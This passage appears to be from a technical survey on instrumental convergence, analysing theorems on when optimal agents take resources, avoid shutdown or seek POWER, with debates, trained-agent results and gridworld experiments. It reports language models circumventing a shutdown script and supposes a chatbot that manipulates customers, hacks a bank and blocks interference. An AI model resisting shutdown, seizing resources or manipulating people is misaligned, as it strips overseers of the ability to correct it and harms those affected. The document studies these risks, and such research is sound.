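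Under Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves idle, then some optimal strategy takes resources from the region. Taking them therefore does no harm to the goal, but leaving the region alone may be just as good.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in the neglected region, even though the agent is indifferent to that region. The conditions are that some plan for the other regions achieves more than the agent could achieve there without outside resources, that a cheap lunch in the neglected region supplies the resources this plan needs when it needs them, and that the plan and the cheap lunch don't compete for resources.

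Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care somewhat about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst utility the region's state can contribute. If the better plan is worth more than u + Δ elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes resources. A strategy that takes nothing gets at most u elsewhere, plus the region's best possible contribution. The better plan gets more than u + Δ elsewhere, plus at least the region's worst contribution, so its total is larger.

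For example, suppose an agent can get a utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 3, the agent takes the resources. If it could change the agent's utility by 5, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes them.

These results don't depend on the correlation between rewards, because they hold separately for each goal that meets the conditions. But a single action that yields one new resource is enough to satisfy the theorem, so showing that an agent would strip the whole region requires a further argument.

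Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is a weighted count of the 1s, with a nonnegative weight for each region.

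Suppose one region has zero weight, all the others have positive weight, and the others contain at least m zeros at the start. Every optimal strategy then burns all the bits in the zero-weight region, or all but one. If that region has positive weight instead, the agent sets some bits there to 1, burns others, and leaves at most one 0. If people lived there and preferred some other pattern of bits, the agent would destroy that pattern in either case.

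### When a narrow goal needs resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so yields a net gain. They argue that even with plentiful resources elsewhere, such an agent would leave humanity alone only if taking the resources around humans would use up more than those resources are worth. They consider this unlikely, since a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. They expect the agent to trade with people only while it gains more from trade than it would from force.

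This argument requires that more resources still improve the result, and equally narrow goals can differ in this. An agent that wants to know as many digits of π as possible can always use another computer, but an agent that wants only the first hundred can get them from a phone and gains nothing from more computers. In the Bit Universe, if only three zeros remain outside the neglected region, the agent needs only three units of energy, so it is optimal to burn three bits in that region and leave the rest.

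Thorstad suggests that bounding an agent's utility or making the agent risk-averse could discourage it from taking resources. In the model, neither change is enough by itself. Every utility function is already bounded because the number of possible states is finite, and a bound helps only if the agent can get close to it without the region's resources. The model is also deterministic, so an agent that is risk-averse about its total utility ranks all strategies as before. Risk aversion could matter if taking resources were risky, and diminishing returns within each region could also change the trade-offs.

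Uncertainty can also lead an agent with a limited goal to use more resources. Bostrom points out that an agent built to make exactly a million paperclips may never be certain that it has succeeded. It could keep using resources to check its count, since each check slightly raises the probability of success without setting back any other part of its goal. This doesn't happen in the Bit Universe because the agent there knows everything.

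The requirement that weights are never negative also matters. An agent with negative weights in every region it cares about wants fewer 1s. It can burn the 1s in those regions, which releases energy instead of using it, so it needs nothing from the neglected region. With mixed signs, it can collect energy from the regions with negative weights and use it in those with positive weights. If there are as many regions with negative weights as with positive weights, and half the bits in each region are 0, the energy available is twice what the agent needs. Taking resources from the neglected region is then optional, as in Theorem 1.

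Thorstad also objects that the model takes the region weights as given, with no reason to think that designers would give a low weight to the region where humans live. A high weight would make the agent move resources into that region. This is a fair objection to reading the theorems as a prediction, since they assume a low weight or a small Δ rather than derive it. But a high weight protects the inhabitants only if the agent's utility for the region matches what they want, and in the Bit Universe that utility counts only 1s.

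Thorstad (2026) argues more generally in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent need not pursue everything that would help it. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In terms of Theorem 3, these values make Δ large enough to outweigh the gain. A goal built from very few features is less likely to contain such values, so for most regions Δ is zero and any useful gain outweighs it.

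## Rewards over whole histories

A goal can concern the whole course of events as well as the final state. Someone may care about the order in which they visit three cities, or about never having told a lie. A modeller can represent such a goal with a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history.

An action-observation history lists everything the agent did and everything its sensors registered, while an observation history lists only what the sensors registered. When utilities are independent, whether the agent has any tendency to avoid shutdown depends on which kind of history is used.

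### Counting records after shutdown

Suppose an agent in a deterministic world first chooses between shutting down and staying active, and then has k more steps with two actions at each. While it is active, every choice changes what its sensors register. After shutdown, its actions have no effect, and its sensors register the same blank sequence whatever it does. In the formal model, however, the agent still picks actions after shutdown, and an action-observation history includes them.

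Either first choice therefore leads to 2^k different action-observation histories. If their utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the best history is equally likely to follow either choice, so staying active is optimal with probability 1/2 for every k.

If utility depends on observations alone, shutdown leads to one history and staying active leads to 2^k. Staying active is then best with probability

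2^k/(2^k + 1).

With k = 1 this is the fork again, at 2/3. It is 89% for k = 3 and 99.9% for k = 10.

A utility function over observations is a utility function over full records that gives the same number to any two records with the same observations. The 99.9% therefore comes from taking the evenly balanced case and making the 1,024 records after shutdown perfectly correlated. Each side still has the same number of records, but the agent no longer gains from choosing among those after shutdown. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected utility of the best record after shutdown falls from 0.999 to 0.5, while on the active side it stays at 0.999.

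In the two-room example, correlation among the outcomes in the larger room removed the tendency to choose that room, but here correlation creates a tendency to stay active, because it lies entirely within the shutdown branch. Imperfect correlation also has this effect. If utilities are normal with equal means and variances, k is 10, and only the records after shutdown are correlated with each other, staying active is best for roughly 60% of goals at a correlation of 0.1, 74% at 0.25 and 99% at 0.9.

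One might object that a shut-down agent doesn't choose anything, so its ineffective actions shouldn't count. Tarsney, for example, gives a destroyed agent only one lottery. If an agent's record stopped at shutdown, there would be only one shutdown record even with actions included, and the probability of staying active would again be 2^k/(2^k + 1). The even split requires a record that keeps growing after the agent has lost all influence, and a goal that depends on what the record contains.

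### Flipping pixels

Turner worked out both cases for an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels through a webcam. At each of 50 time steps, it picks a pixel to flip. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips the second pixel at that step, it keeps control for the remaining 49 steps.

Comparing two successive images shows which pixel the agent flipped, so every sequence of flips produces a different observation history. If the agent stays alive, 10,000^49 (or 10^196) histories are possible, compared with only one if it dies. By the orbit theorems, for any utility function over observation histories, flipping the second pixel is at least as good as dying under at least 10^196 of every 10^196 + 1 relabelled versions of that function. If the utilities are independent, 10^196 / (10^196 + 1) is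 also the probability that staying alive is best.

Turner's argument also covers a partial loss of control. Suppose the first action restricts the agent to flipping the first two pixels from then on, instead of killing it. The agent can still produce 2^49 observation histories, about 560 trillion, but the unrestricted branch contains about 10^181 separate copies of that set. Almost all relabelled versions therefore favour avoiding the restriction.

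The tendency to seek power disappears when utility functions are defined over action-observation histories. Both first actions lead to the same number of histories, so a relabelling can swap the two sets completely, and equally many relabelled versions of a utility function strictly favour each action. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a random goal of this kind will tend to look like random twitching.

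He then compares these results with rewards on states, using a four-pixel image. The agent is patient and stays forever in the last state it reaches, so only the final image and whether the agent is alive matter. The table gives the probability that staying alive beats dying when each distinct item has an independent utility.

| What utility depends on | Distinct items after dying | Distinct items after staying alive | Staying alive is best |
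|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 4^49 | 4^49 | 50% |
| Observations | 1 | 4^49 | All but about 3 in 10^30 |
| Final state | 1 | 16 | 94% |

Turner's count of 16 final states includes every possible four-pixel image, but each step flips exactly one pixel, so only half of those images are reachable after a fixed number of steps. The last figure should strictly be 8/9, or 89%. This correction doesn't change his point that the tendency is far weaker for rewards on states than for utilities over observation histories.

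Correlation also explains this weakening. A reward on the final state gives the same value to all histories that end in the same image, so the about 3 × 10^29 histories on the surviving side fall into a handful of groups. Ignoring actions creates the tendency by merging the records after death, but ignoring everything before the final image also merges records on the surviving side, which weakens the tendency. Turner infers that an ideal planner could be far more dangerous with a random utility function over observation histories than with a random reward function over states.

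These counts assume that nothing in the world is random. A commenter asked what happens if one first action adds a light whose final colour is randomly one of two, and another adds a light with three possible colours. Each plan then leads to a lottery over two or three histories, and no relabelling can turn one kind into the other. Turner agreed that the theorems don't apply there. Counting options can also mislead in such cases. Suppose each side offers 1,000 plans and every history has an independent normal utility with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over three histories cancels more of the variation than averaging over two, so the best plan has an expected utility of about 1.9 with the three-coloured light and 2.3 with the two-coloured one.

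Turner has since added a note saying he considers the technical claims correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because a policy trained on a reward function need not have that function as its goal.

### The unread blog and the chatbot

Whether a history includes the agent's actions can depend on a seemingly trivial detail of the model. A commenter called Ofer made this point about POWER with the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the possible states form a regular tree, in which every state leads to the same number of new ones.

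With IID rewards, all states at the same depth of such a tree have equal POWER, because the futures open to them have the same shape. (If the tree never ends, all its states have equal POWER.) The agent moves down one level at every step, so it always chooses between states of equal POWER. Adding an unread blog has therefore removed every difference in POWER between the agent's choices, although it hasn't changed the student's real abilities.

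Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that modellers aren't free to describe the states however they like. The way the world works, the form of the agent's observations (such as camera images or Pac-Man screens) and the outputs it acts through together fix the MDP. Turner argues that a sceptic who split being caught by the red ghost into an enormous number of game-over states, so that most reward functions favoured being caught, would be making a false factual claim about how the agent encodes its observations.

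This reply is convincing for an agent with a known design. But as another commenter objected, the designer still chooses what the agent's observations contain, and could include a log of its actions. Turner himself observes that adding the previous action to each observation turns a utility function over action-observation histories into one over observation histories. Even without an added log, the complete present state reveals every past action if the dynamics are deterministic and reversible and no two actions have the same effect.

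Ofer's main example was a salesperson chatbot whose state is all the text in the conversation. If it can keep writing after the customer closes the browser window, the possible conversations form a regular tree, and POWER under IID rewards is again equal at every choice. Ofer argued that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still seek power. If its reward were the money the customer pays, the best message might be one that manipulates the customer, takes over computers and stops anyone from interfering.

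Turner denied that this was instrumental convergence, which requires most goals, not just one, to favour an action. He argued that the chatbot has no power to gain or lose, because nothing that happens in the world can affect its ability to write text. Its situation has the same structure as that of an agent filling a series of blank slots with strings, and nobody would expect most goals to favour some strings over others.

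The two were partly discussing different models, which Ofer said was his fault. He meant each state to specify the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, where the chatbot's text appears as if by magic. People in that world could interfere with the chatbot's plan without stopping its text. In one of his examples, the chatbot gets a customer's computer to hack a bank and send the company trillions of dollars, until someone at the bank notices and shuts down the compromised system. New text would keep appearing, so the tree would stay regular, but the chatbot would lose the payments.

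A smaller case shows how the two positions differ. Suppose a chatbot can open with an offensive message, which makes the customer close the window, or a polite one, which keeps the customer reading. Either way, it then writes ten more messages, with two choices for each. If every transcript has an independent utility, both openings are optimal equally often, as Turner says. But suppose utility depends only on whether the customer pays, and a customer who keeps reading will pay or not depending on the messages. Goals that favour payment then require the polite opening, while goals that favour non-payment allow either, since the chatbot can be polite and still fail to make the sale. The polite opening is therefore optimal for every such goal, and the offensive one for only half of them.

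The effect isn't specific to payment. If an offended customer always does the same thing, while one who keeps reading can be led to do any of m other things, and the utilities of these results are independent, then the polite opening is best with probability m/(m+1). The tree of transcripts is the same in all these cases. Turner's argument from identical structure works only if the distribution over goals treats all transcripts alike. A distribution over goals about the customer doesn't, because each such goal gives equal utility to all transcripts that leave the customer in the same condition, including the 1,024 that the customer never reads.

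Turner makes a similar observation about adding a log to the model. If a modeller draws IID rewards for the original states and carries them over to the enlarged model, all copies of a state that differ only in the log share one reward, and every optimality probability stays the same. The tendency to seek power disappears only if the modeller draws a new reward for each combination of state and log.

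### Whether simple goals restore the tendency

Ofer proposed weighting each reward function by how likely people are to meet an AI system that pursues it, which would favour functions with short descriptions. Turner agreed that anyone could calculate POWER and optimality probabilities under this weighting, but doubted that it would restore the tendency in models that contain a log. For any short sequence of actions, it is easy to write a reward of 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise, so simple goals can favour any opening. He argued that such goals are much harder to find without a log, and challenged Ofer to write a reward on the states of Pac-Man that makes an optimal player begin by circling the level counterclockwise.

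Ofer replied that a reward which depends on many arbitrary actions needs a long description, so few such rewards are simple. Ofer also argued that a log is a tiny part of the world, no more special than a particular blog or video recording, and that most simple goals would not involve it. Turner objected that an ordinary recording stops reflecting the agent's choices once the agent is dead. Ofer responded with the example of a robot sealed in a box. The robot can't affect anything outside, so it is effectively dead if the box is small enough, but its movements still produce different physical states.

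A smooth distribution, unlike an IID one, would give most of those states similar rewards, provided the modeller measures the distance between states by how much of the world differs. The robot's choices in the box would then make little difference to its reward.

Nobody in these exchanges proved that simplicity restores the tendency. Rohin Shah sketched an argument that each reward function that discourages keeping options open has many relabelled versions that encourage it, each only slightly longer to describe. A commenter pointed out that it takes about ten bits to specify one of 1,024 versions. If each extra bit halves the probability, the 1,024 versions together are only as probable as the original, and the bits needed to describe the environment and the relabelling procedure make them less probable still. Shah withdrew the claim. The objection defeats his argument, but simple goals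 could still have the tendency, since many of the relabelled functions may have shorter descriptions that don't rely on relabelling.

Turner and Ofer ended up agreeing on more than their argument suggests. Turner wrote that the goals people might give an agent are generally very structured, so he still expected instrumental convergence in practice, perhaps through a preference for simple reward functions. He denied only that it holds for most unstructured goals in a model with a log.

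Suppose a fraction q of goals depend only on observations and the rest depend on full records of observations and actions, with independent utilities in each group. With ten binary choices after the first, staying active is best with probability 0.999q + 0.5(1 − q), which is about 60% when q is 0.2. The goals that depend on full records weaken the tendency to stay active here but don't reverse it, because they favour neither option.

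A goal about actions may well favour seeking power or avoiding it if someone has designed the goal. Turner relays a suggested utility function that is 0 for any history in which the agent disables the means of correcting it, and otherwise equals a positive reward for the final state. An optimal agent with this utility function never takes the disabling action, no matter how many outcomes that would keep open. It may still manipulate people into not correcting it, because the function penalises only the disabling action.

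## Goals already shaped by training

Training gives an agent evidence about only some states. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting coins has probably learned to value states with coins, but it may never have visited anything like a server room or a shutdown screen. Even if every state's reward had the same distribution before training, the distributions differ afterwards, because training narrows them for the states the agent visited and leaves the rest unchanged.

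### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the orbit theorems to trained agents. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function can differ from the one the trainers used and only has to make the agent's behaviour optimal in the states it visited during training. All reward functions that meet this condition form the training-compatible goal set.

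In the platform game CoinRun, the coin always sits at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both belong to the set of rewards consistent with training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

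Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training picks one reward function from the set uniformly at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that this assumption needs refining when the set is infinite, and suggests limiting rewards to finitely many levels.

Krakovna and Kramar take the words "probable" and "predictive" in their title from Rohin Shah. A power-seeking incentive is probable if it is likely to arise in trained agents, and predictive if it lets us foresee undesirable behaviour in new situations. It is hard to meet both requirements because a broad set of goals is more likely to include the one the agent learned, but the goals in it favour different behaviour outside training. Krakovna and Kramar look for one behaviour that most of these goals favour.

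### Shutdown or continuing

In the model, the agent is in a new state, one it did not see in training. One action there leads with certainty to a terminal shutdown state, and the other actions let the agent continue. The shutdown state is also new, all rewards are zero or positive, and the agent cannot reach any state from training.

The agent receives the shutdown state's reward, r_T, only once. If it continues, it may be able to reach a state that it can revisit forever, with reward r_R. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to that state, counting from the first step after the choice. V grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the state and can then stay there, V exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.82.

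If V exceeds 1 and shutdown is optimal, then r_T must be at least V·r_R, because continuing earns at least that much. So r_T is larger than r_R, unless both are zero. Swapping the two rewards means that continuing earns at least V·r_T and shutdown earns only r_R, so the agent continues.

If n revisitable states have V above 1, each goal that favours shutdown has n such partners, and no two of these goals share a partner. The retargetability theorem then implies that goals that favour continuing outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1. With four such states, at least 80% of the training-compatible goals that strictly prefer one option favour continuing.

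The share of goals that favor avoiding shutdown can be much higher than the theorem guarantees. With one revisitable state, γ = 0.99 and independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees only half. But if the agent can step straight into that state and stay, V is 100 and the share is 99.5%.

Most of that extra margin comes from the assumption that rewards are never negative. If both rewards are symmetric around zero, shutdown is best half the time, because it avoids endless penalties. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the uniform case, shutdown becomes best for 99.5% of goals. In the fork, where the agent stays in the shutdown state A for ever and keeps collecting A's reward, subtracting a constant doesn't change which option is best. A modeller therefore has to decide whether a goal can still value the world after shutdown, and that choice can affect the result more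 than the number of options does.

### The step that frees the new rewards

The proof requires each swapped reward function to stay in the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar argue that it does, because any rearrangement of the unvisited states' rewards leaves the rewards the agent received in training unchanged.

This step requires one more condition, because swapping rewards can produce a goal that is not training-compatible. Suppose the agent spent its training in a room worth 1 per step and never used the door. The door leads to the new state, where the agent can choose shutdown, worth 5 once, or a second room, worth 0 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and leaving about 5, so staying is optimal. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the second room makes that room worth 5 per step and leaving worth about 490. An agent with the swapped goal would have used the door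 during training, so that goal is not training-compatible.

Krakovna and Kramar rule out a path from the new state back to the training states, but in this example there is a path from the training states to the new one. This step in the argument is valid if the agent couldn't have reached the new region on its own, as in CoinRun, where someone else loads the level. If the agent could have gone there but didn't, its behaviour is evidence about what it expects to find there.

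Even when the swap is allowed, the swapped goal is equally likely only because goals are assumed to be drawn uniformly. This assumption treats an unvisited state the same way whether it is almost identical to a training state or unlike all of them, but the two cases differ if goals generalise smoothly.

### Smooth generalisation

In the fork with independent normal rewards of variance 1, if training has raised the mean of A by one standard deviation and left B and C at zero, A is best with probability 63%, up from 33%. Lowering A's mean by the same amount reduces that probability to 11%. A is still less likely to be best when there are more alternatives. With ten independent outcomes on the right instead of two, the same increase in its mean raises the probability from 9% to 32%.

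In this example, the orbit argument still pairs each goal that favours A with one that favours B, but the two are no longer equally probable. If A's reward exceeds B's by 2, the swapped reward function is e^(−2) times, or about 14%, as likely as the original. This ratio shrinks as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no fixed fraction of the original guarantee holds.

A Gaussian process shows where such differences in mean come from. Suppose all rewards start with mean 0 and variance 1, and training reveals that a certain state has reward y. If another state's reward has correlation k with it, the updated distribution has

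mean ky and variance 1 − k².

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* gives the general version of this rule and notes that beliefs about points far from the data barely change.

The next table applies the rule, with the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), to a shutdown state A at various distances from one training state. B and C are far from the training state and from each other, and an agent that enters A stays there permanently.

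| Distance from A to the training state, in length-scales | A best, training reward +2 | A best, training reward 0 | A best, training reward −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| 1 | 72% | 31% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 28% | 0.6% |

At a distance of three length-scales from the states seen in training, the option effect is intact, and going right is best about two times in three. At one length-scale, the value learned in training outweighs the option effect. Most goals favour shutdown if it resembles a state that training rewarded. If it resembles a state that training penalised, such as losing a game, the agent avoids it far more often than counting options would suggest.

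The middle column shows a smaller effect. Learning that a state like A is average leaves A's mean at zero but reduces its variance, so A is less likely to be very good. As A becomes more similar to the training state, its probability of being best falls to 25%. A neutral experience of something like shutdown therefore slightly strengthens the tendency to keep options open.

For learned values to dominate, training must give the agent reason to distinguish between the outcomes it now faces. Being close to training is not enough. If A, B and C are equally correlated with the training state, training affects only a component that all three rewards share, so the probability of going right does not change.

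Varied training does this better than repetition. Suppose A has correlation 0.5 with each of two training states, both with reward 1. If those two states are unrelated, A's mean rises to 1 and its variance falls to 0.5. If they are near-copies of each other, the second adds almost nothing, and A's mean rises only to about 0.5. (This is one way to read the objection, which Thorstad raises, that broad training leaves less room for goals to misgeneralise.)

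In the calculation, the agent learns the exact reward of a visited state. This is a stronger assumption than that of Krakovna and Kramar, who require only that the goal make the agent's behaviour optimal there, which many different reward values may do. Modelling training as a noisy measurement of the reward weakens its influence on nearby states, so the option effect persists in states closer to those visited in training.

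The calculation also treats shutdown as permanent. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, so the learned reward would have to be very large to compete with that of a state a patient agent can revisit a hundred times.

### What maze agents learned to want

Experiments can test whether goals spread to similar states. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. Afterwards, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

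Training did not determine these preferences, because the agents had to pursue only one goal at a time. If each agent's goal were drawn uniformly from those compatible with training, every new maze would consist of new states with unrelated rewards, and an agent would have no reason to favour the same object in two different mazes. But the agents were far more consistent. Brown and Young fitted one score per object for each agent trained without distracting objects, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

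The preferences also followed resemblance to the training goal. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with it, and shape generally counted for more than colour. Brown and Young fitted a model in which, after training on an object with feature list φ, the value of another object with feature list φ′ is approximately

(1/τ) × (φ′ᵀSSᵀφ) / (φᵀSSᵀφ).

Here 1/τ is the value the training goal ends up with, and the matrix S describes how strongly the network responds to each feature. This has the same form as the Gaussian-process rule, with kernel φ′ᵀSSᵀφ. The fraction measures how much of the learned value carries over.

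In the model, each stage of training changes the agent's values only as far as the new goal requires, so older preferences can survive. The agents also went on valuing features of their first goal even when the second goal lacked them. A shutdown state could therefore be valued because of something that trainers rewarded early and no longer reward. Gaussian-process conditioning does not account for the order of training, but this simplification seems tolerable here because a version of Brown and Young's model that also ignored order fitted nearly as well.

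These results are strong evidence against the uniform draw, at least for agents of this kind, but they don't refute the conclusion about shutdown. The swap argument requires only that swapping the rewards of shutdown and a revisitable state produces a goal about as probable as the original, which could be true if neither state resembles anything in training. The mazes offered no choice between shutdown and continuing, and all the agents used one type of network and one training algorithm. During training, each step that didn't reach the goal had a reward of −0.1, which violates the assumption that rewards are never negative.

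### From a set of goals to one system

Nobody appears to have tested Krakovna and Kramar's theorem directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as analytic, not experimental, and calls it an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent may misgeneralise if it is trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals. The lemma covers only what can happen and doesn't estimate how often agents end up with the wrong goal, or how often that goal favours avoiding shutdown.

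Tests on language models show how much a count of compatible goals leaves out. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. With an instruction to comply in the user's prompt, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

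The theorem doesn't strictly cover these models, because their training text surely contains situations similar to the test. But suppose it did, and that the prompts with and without the extra instruction were both new situations leading to the same number of revisitable states. The theorem would then give the same bound for both prompts, even though GPT-5's behaviour changed almost completely between them. Predicting that change requires knowing what the model learned about instructions, but under the uniform draw, that learning has no effect outside training.

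Under the theorem's assumptions, a perfect training record doesn't rule out many goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Anyone relying on that record also needs evidence about how the agent generalises, for example from tests in varied and unfamiliar settings where shutdown would interfere with the task.

If 99% of compatible goals favour continuing, it doesn't follow that 99% of trained systems will avoid shutdown. Systems with similar architectures and training data probably share the same biases about which features matter, so nearly all of them could learn goals from the remaining 1%, or nearly none.

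## Experiments with random reward functions

A computer can measure POWER on maps too large to solve by hand, by drawing many reward functions, finding the optimal policy for each and averaging the results. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo did this at Gladstone AI in 2022. All their published results use rewards that are independent across states.

### POWER in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems* (Harris and Suo, 2022), an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. Each cell's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Harris and Suo found the optimal policies by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values settle. They don't report how many reward functions they averaged over, but about a thousand would have been enough for the short-sighted results. At a cell with four possible moves,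 the value has a standard deviation of about 0.16 across reward functions, so averaging over a thousand reward functions gives the cell's POWER to within about 0.005.

The experiments used a 3 by 3 grid, a maze of 31 cells and an irregular map of 220 cells. On the small grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. In the maze, with a discount rate of γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. For an agent this short-sighted, only the best reward within one move matters, and that reward averages about 0.67 at a dead end, 0.75 in a corridor and 0.80 at a three-way junction.

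At γ = 0.99 the highest POWER moves to the middle of the maze. Harris and Suo compare two junctions that offer equally many moves. One is at least ten steps from the far corner, while the other is at most seven steps from any cell. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. The 220-cell map shows the same shift from local junctions to central cells. (The post gives the short-sighted agent's discount rate there as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another.)

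This pull towards the centre arises partly because the rewards are independent. The best cell is equally likely to be anywhere, so a patient agent gains by starting where its average distance to the cells is short. On the 3 by 3 grid, a randomly chosen cell is on average 1.33 steps from the centre and 2 steps from a corner.

Harris and Suo say that POWER becomes concentrated in fewer cells as the horizon lengthens, which they take as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for those cells. But the concentration is only relative. Turner and colleagues proved a bound that limits the difference in POWER between two neighbouring cells to 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For the short-sighted agent, a dead end and a three-way junction differ by 0.13. A longer horizon therefore moves the peak to the centre but also makes POWER more even across cells.

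They also write that POWER always increases with the horizon. This is true on their maps, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in every MDP. If, from some state, the agent can spend one step in any of three rooms but must then move to the same final state and stay there, the first state's POWER with uniformly distributed rewards falls from 3/4 to 1/2 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

The maze has no shutdown state, and the agent can walk back out of every dead end. The experiment therefore measures how valuable positions are, and doesn't test whether agents avoid giving up options permanently. A high-POWER cell also need not be one that most optimal agents visit, so it would be too strong to say of these maps, as *The Veto Variable* says of power-seeking, that researchers have now measured it at gridworld scale.

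### Two agents and two kinds of correlation

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, put two agents in the same maze. Agent H, which represents a human, first learns an optimal policy for each of its reward functions while the other agent moves at random. Agent A, which represents a powerful AI, then learns its optimal policies against H's fixed ones. A state is now a pair of positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states.

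In this model, H's and A's rewards in the same state can be correlated, which describes how far their goals agree. Each agent's own rewards can also be correlated across states, which describes how smooth its goal is. In this maze, Harris and Suo set the correlation between the agents to zero and drew each agent's rewards independently across all 961 states.

They then calculated the correlation between H's POWER and A's POWER across states. A negative correlation means that states that are good for one agent's prospects tend to be bad for the other's.

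| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Harris and Suo use the term "instrumental misalignment by default" for the tendency of agents with unrelated goals to compete. For example, when the agents may not share a cell, a far-sighted agent A has the most POWER when it can trap agent H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor γ rose above about 0.9.

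When the agents may share a cell, neither can block the other, and the negative correlation comes from the way the model assigns rewards. Every pair of positions has its own reward, so the rewards in the cells around H change completely whenever A moves. H learned its policy while A moved at random, so it chooses the move with the best average over A's possible next positions. The more moves A has, the more similar these averages are, and the less H gains by choosing. For a very short-sighted H with four moves, this reasoning gives a POWER of about 0.67 when A has three moves and 0.65 when A has four. Harris and Suo report 0.680 with A in a corridor and 0.653 with A at a junction.

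Suppose that each agent's reward depends only on its own cell. H's rewards are then perfectly correlated across all states in which H is in the same place. If the agents may share cells, neither can affect the other. Each agent's POWER then depends only on its own position, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER over all 961 pairs of positions is exactly zero. Correlation across states therefore removes the whole effect in the top row of the table, even though the agents' goals are as unrelated as before. The blocking effect could survive, since it comes from physical interference.

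Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. Their suggested follow-ups include changing the reward distribution, because rewards in the real world are sparser and often follow power laws. Their code, a toolkit called POWERplay, was released on 24 October 2022, according to *Power Seeking (AI)*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

### Agents trained for many possible rewards

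Work on zero-shot reinforcement learning has varied the reward distribution directly, though not to study power-seeking. A zero-shot agent trains in an environment before it is given a reward function, then must act on that function without further training.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts zero-shot methods into two groups. Reward-free methods learn which states each policy visits and, once the reward is known, pick the policy whose visited states earn the most. Pseudo reward-free methods train on sampled reward functions and rely on the samples being varied enough to cover later tasks. These methods require choosing a distribution over reward functions, as does any calculation of POWER.

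An influential choice came from Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. Their training rewards came in equal parts from three families:

- Single goals: the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches a randomly chosen state, and 0 once it is there.
- Linear functions: the reward is a weighted sum of the state's measurements. Each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, but has a 90% chance of being set to zero.
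- Neural networks: a small network with random weights turns the state's measurements into a reward between −1 and 1.

As with the fork and the two rooms, single goals are sparse in states and the linear functions are sparse in features. The reward from a linear function also changes gradually across states, while the reward for a single goal jumps at the goal. Frans and colleagues included the networks as a middle level of complexity.

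Frans and colleagues' method needs rewards to be related across states. A neural network, the encoder, compresses the rewards of 32 states into a short list of numbers. During training, a decoder uses that list to predict the rewards of eight other states. If rewards were independent across states, the 32 would not help predict the other eight, and the encoder would have nothing useful to learn. Frans and colleagues likewise say that completely random functions can't be compressed. An agent in Harris and Suo's maze doesn't have this problem, because it learns with access to the whole reward function.

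Frans and colleagues trained the agent only on recorded movements, then tested it with a four-legged robot in a maze, two simulated walking bodies and a robot arm in a kitchen. It averaged 57 on a scale from 0 to 100. Two earlier zero-shot methods, the forward-backward method and successor features, averaged 24 and 18, although they used 5,120 rewards per task and the new method used 32. But when the two walking bodies were rewarded for speed, the new method scored 34 and 20, while the forward-backward method scored 64 and 51.

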